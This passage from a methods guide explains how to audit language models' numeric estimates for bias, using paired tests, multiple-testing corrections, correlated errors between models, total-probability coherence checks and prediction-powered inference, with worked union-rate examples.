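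Asking new questions therefore helps more than rerunning the same ones. Single GDP answers varied by about 0.79 points from run to run. If that also holds for the 2010s, detecting the bias would take about 224 quarters with one run per quarter (224 calls to the model), or 148 quarters with ten runs averaged for each (1,480 calls). Even unlimited runs would reduce this only to about 139 quarters, because averaging doesn't remove the errors that the model repeats.

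In the paired tests, by contrast, more runs per text reduce the number of questions needed. The auditor asks for the same figure after two opposing texts and subtracts one answer from the other. The repeated error cancels if it is the same in both answers, which leaves only the noise between runs. With noise of 0.79 points, detecting a difference of 0.24 points takes about 170 questions with one run per text, but fewer than 20 with ten. A sample that small would be weak evidence about other questions, so an auditor who wants a general result should still use more.

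### Testing many patterns at once

An audit that runs all eight tests in the table has a substantial chance of reporting a bias that the model doesn't have. If the model has none of the eight biases and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%, assuming the tests are independent. Splitting the results by country, topic and decade adds many more chances for false alarms.

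The Holm correction, which Shah and colleagues used when comparing answers under the tract and block-group labels, keeps the overall chance of a false positive at or below 5%. The auditor sorts the tests from smallest to largest p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no bias. With eight tests, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05 / 8, or 0.00625. If it passes, the next must be at most 0.05 / 7, or about 0.0071, and so on until one fails. If the three smallest are 0.004, 0.01 and 0.03, only the first passes, although each would be significant on its own.

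The auditor can also search one half of the questions for any pattern, then test the patterns found on the other half. The auditor should also fix the number of questions in advance, because an ordinary margin of error is valid only for a sample size chosen beforehand (*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, 2026). Someone who checks the result after every ten questions and stops at the first significant result will report many biases that don't exist.

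### Errors that ordinary review misses

Reviewers should check a random sample of ordinary-looking figures as well as the implausible ones they often look for, such as a union rate of 90%. Checking implausible values catches swapped shares and misplaced decimal points, but a pull toward typical values produces errors that look more plausible than the truth. A filter for unusual values would be more likely to flag the correct public-sector union rate of 32.9% than a wrong answer of 28.5%.

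Averaging several runs removes only noise, and close agreement between the runs can even make a biased figure look reliable.

A second model is a better check, but it often makes the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models on two collections of test questions and found that pairs of models often gave the same answer when both were wrong. This was more common among models from the same developer or with a similar design, but it also happened among unrelated models. One Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The paper also correlated the signed errors in models' numeric scores for résumés. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so replacing both models with more accurate ones doesn't make their errors more independent.

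Voting among models has the same weakness, because models can make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the vote did not always pick its answer. Models will agree on an exact wrong number less often, since multiple-choice questions have only a few wrong options, but their numbers can still all be too high.

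The benefit of averaging several models depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. If each of m unbiased models has the same error variance s², and the correlation between any two is ρ, the variance of their average is

s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / m)

With an error correlation of ρ = 0.6 between models, averaging five models reduces the RMSE by about 18%, and averaging any number of them can't reduce it by more than 23%. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all the models share. For an audit, agreement between two models is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement with a published table.

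### Models that credit impossible statistics

Some users ask a model to review numbers that another model or a colleague has produced. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested how well six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, notice numbers that can't be right. Each model read a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a figure, then gave its own estimate. In one version, three sources put a company's customer retention at around 82%, while an analyst put it at 49%, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.97% to 49.03%. The analyst's sample had 2,400 customers, which should give an interval from about 47% to 51%, more than 60 times as wide.

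The researchers varied only how the analyst presented the figure. Describing a sound method moved the models' estimates most of the way toward the analyst's number. Adding valid statistics moved them further, and adding impossible ones had about 74% of that extra effect. A careful reader would give impossible statistics no extra weight. Irrelevant technical jargon had little effect, so the models did not simply respond to anything that sounded scientific.

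All six models identified the narrow interval at least 95% of the time when they reviewed the claim by itself. They did worse on other flaws, and none recognized an impossibly small p-value more than 23% of the time. They also criticized every valid claim, so criticism from a model is not evidence that a number is wrong.

The models rarely used this ability when they had four sources to combine. The five models whose reasoning the researchers could read questioned the narrow interval in 12% to 29% of replies, depending on the model, and roughly half to three-quarters of those replies still endorsed the analyst. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious and then estimated 52–55%, close to the analyst's 49%.

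A general instruction to evaluate the sources critically had almost no effect. A checklist that named the exact flaws reduced the influence of impossible statistics on some models, but it usually reduced the influence of valid ones too. On a scale where 0 means following the other sources and 1 means following the analyst, the checklist lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score from 0.67 to 0.28 for impossible statistics and from 0.68 to 0.50 for valid ones. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket skepticism. That description seems too harsh for GPT-5.4, whose score fell from 0.48 to 0.26 for impossible statistics and only from 0.58 to 0.54 for valid ones. But for Qwen 32B, the checklist raised both scores.

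It is safer to give a reviewing model one claim at a time, without the surrounding discussion, and to have a program check the arithmetic, such as the width of an interval or whether shares add up to 100%.

### Checks without an answer key

Often nobody has published the true figures, which may be why someone asked the model in the first place. The auditor can then test whether the model's answers fit together. For nested counts, this is the coherence error. For rates and probabilities, the corresponding rule is the law of total probability:

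overall rate = sum over all groups of (group's share × rate within the group)

About 15% of American wage and salary workers are in the public sector. Weighting the official union rates of 32.9% for the public sector and 5.9% for the private sector by their shares of workers gives 0.15 × 32.9 + 0.85 × 5.9, or about 10.0%, which matches the published overall rate. If a model answers 28.5% for the public sector, 8% for the private sector, 15% for the public share and 10% for the overall rate, its first three answers give an overall rate of 11.1%. The auditor can tell without looking anything up that at least one of the four answers must be wrong.

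Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a general test in *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*. They divide a population into described subgroups, ask the model about each one, weight the answers by the subgroups' shares and compare the combined result with the model's direct answer for the whole population. According to Shah and colleagues' summary, the models' estimates violated the law of total probability. When the models answered in the role of group members, combining finer subgroups often came closer to the real data than asking about the whole population, a pattern Wolf and colleagues call the macro fallacy. Adding up the parts also gave a more accurate total for Cook County than asking for it directly.

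Combining the parts doesn't always help. Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, applied the same principle to two systems that sort short texts into categories. Each system chose a specific category directly, or chose a broad category first and then a specific one within it. On a set of customer requests, combining the two steps lowered one system's accuracy by 22.9 percentage points and raised the other's by 21.3. In one case, the first system correctly recognized a request to pay an electricity bill when choosing directly. When it had to choose a broad category first, it chose utilities instead of banking, and the correct answer dropped to zero. A gap between the two routes shows that something is wrong, but an auditor needs verified examples to tell which route is better.

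The size of the gap also depends on the question. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven recent models against the law of total probability and measured the gaps in log-odds. In one group of questions, the average gap for GPT was 0.012 when the prompt fully specified the problem and 0.164 when it described the problem only qualitatively. For Claude Haiku, the gaps were 0.376 and 0.798. A gap of 0.798 is the difference between 50% and 69%. A model whose answers are consistent when the prompt supplies all the numbers may therefore be inconsistent when it has to estimate them itself.

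Like other coherence checks, this one cannot detect some biases. If a model overstates every union rate by a fifth, the sector rates become 39.5% and 7.1% and the overall rate becomes 12%, which are still almost perfectly consistent with one another.

### Correcting an average with a small verified sample

If the auditor can look up true figures for a small random sample, that sample can also correct the average of all the model's answers. Suppose a researcher wants the average union rate of 10,000 towns, has a model's answer for each one and can afford to verify another 100 towns. Using only the model's answers risks a bias, and using only the 100 verified rates wastes the rest. A method called prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines them:

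corrected average = average model answer in the unverified towns + average of (true rate − model answer) in the verified towns

If the model's answers average 11.2% in the unverified towns, and its answers in the verified towns are on average 1.1 points above the true rates, the corrected average is 10.1%. This correction subtracts the model's average signed error in the verified towns, so the result is unbiased however biased the model is.

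Its variance has two parts:

variance = (variance of model answers / N) + (variance of errors / n)

Here N is the number of unverified towns and n is the number of verified ones. Suppose the standard deviation is 4 points for the true rates and 3 points each for the model's answers and its errors. The standard error of the corrected average is then about 0.30 points, compared with 4 / √100 = 0.40 for the verified towns alone. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* expresses such gains as an effective sample size, the number of verified figures that would give the same precision without the model. In this example, it is about 176 instead of 100.

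If the model's errors vary more than the true rates do, this version is worse than ignoring the model. A refined version, PPI++, therefore multiplies every model answer by a weight λ:

corrected average = λ × average model answer in the unverified towns + average of (true rate − λ × model answer) in the verified towns

Setting the weight λ to 0 removes the model's answers from the formula, and setting it to 1 gives the original version. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the result is unbiased for any fixed weight. When there are far more unverified figures than verified ones, the best weight is almost exactly the calibration slope. A model whose answers are too spread out therefore gets a weight below 1.

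How much work this saves depends on r, the correlation between the model's answers and the true values. Chen and colleagues derive a rule of thumb that the number of verified figures needed falls by a fraction r², so a model with r² = 0.9 cuts it by up to 90%. An auditor who has measured the pull slope and the calibration slope can multiply them to get r². For GPT-6.1 Sol's block-group populations, r² was about 0.22 on a logarithmic scale, so estimating the average logarithm of population would take about 78 verified figures instead of 100. The saving could be far larger for figures the model recalls rather than estimates.

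Researchers who simulate survey participants face the same choice between trusting a model and correcting it. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) criticize the common practice of checking a model against people in one study and then trusting it in another. They cite two large comparisons in which simulated effects correlated with human effects at about 0.85 and 0.5, but the models overestimated the effects in both. A model can therefore have a large bias even when the correlation is high, and the bias may be different in a new study. They favor statistical correction with a human sample, but warn that the gains may be small where behavior varies a lot.

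In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o simulate the participants in three foreign policy experiments on how people judge threats and risks. The simulations could get the size of an effect wrong, but adding them to a human sample that overrepresented certain groups sometimes improved the estimate.

The correction depends on how the auditor chooses the verified figures. If the 100 towns are the ones whose rates were easiest to find, most will be large. The model probably makes smaller errors on large towns, so the correction will be too small for the rest. The method also corrects only the average. Subtracting 1.1 points from the answer for a single town could make that answer less accurate, and correcting the average for one region requires verified figures from towns in that region.
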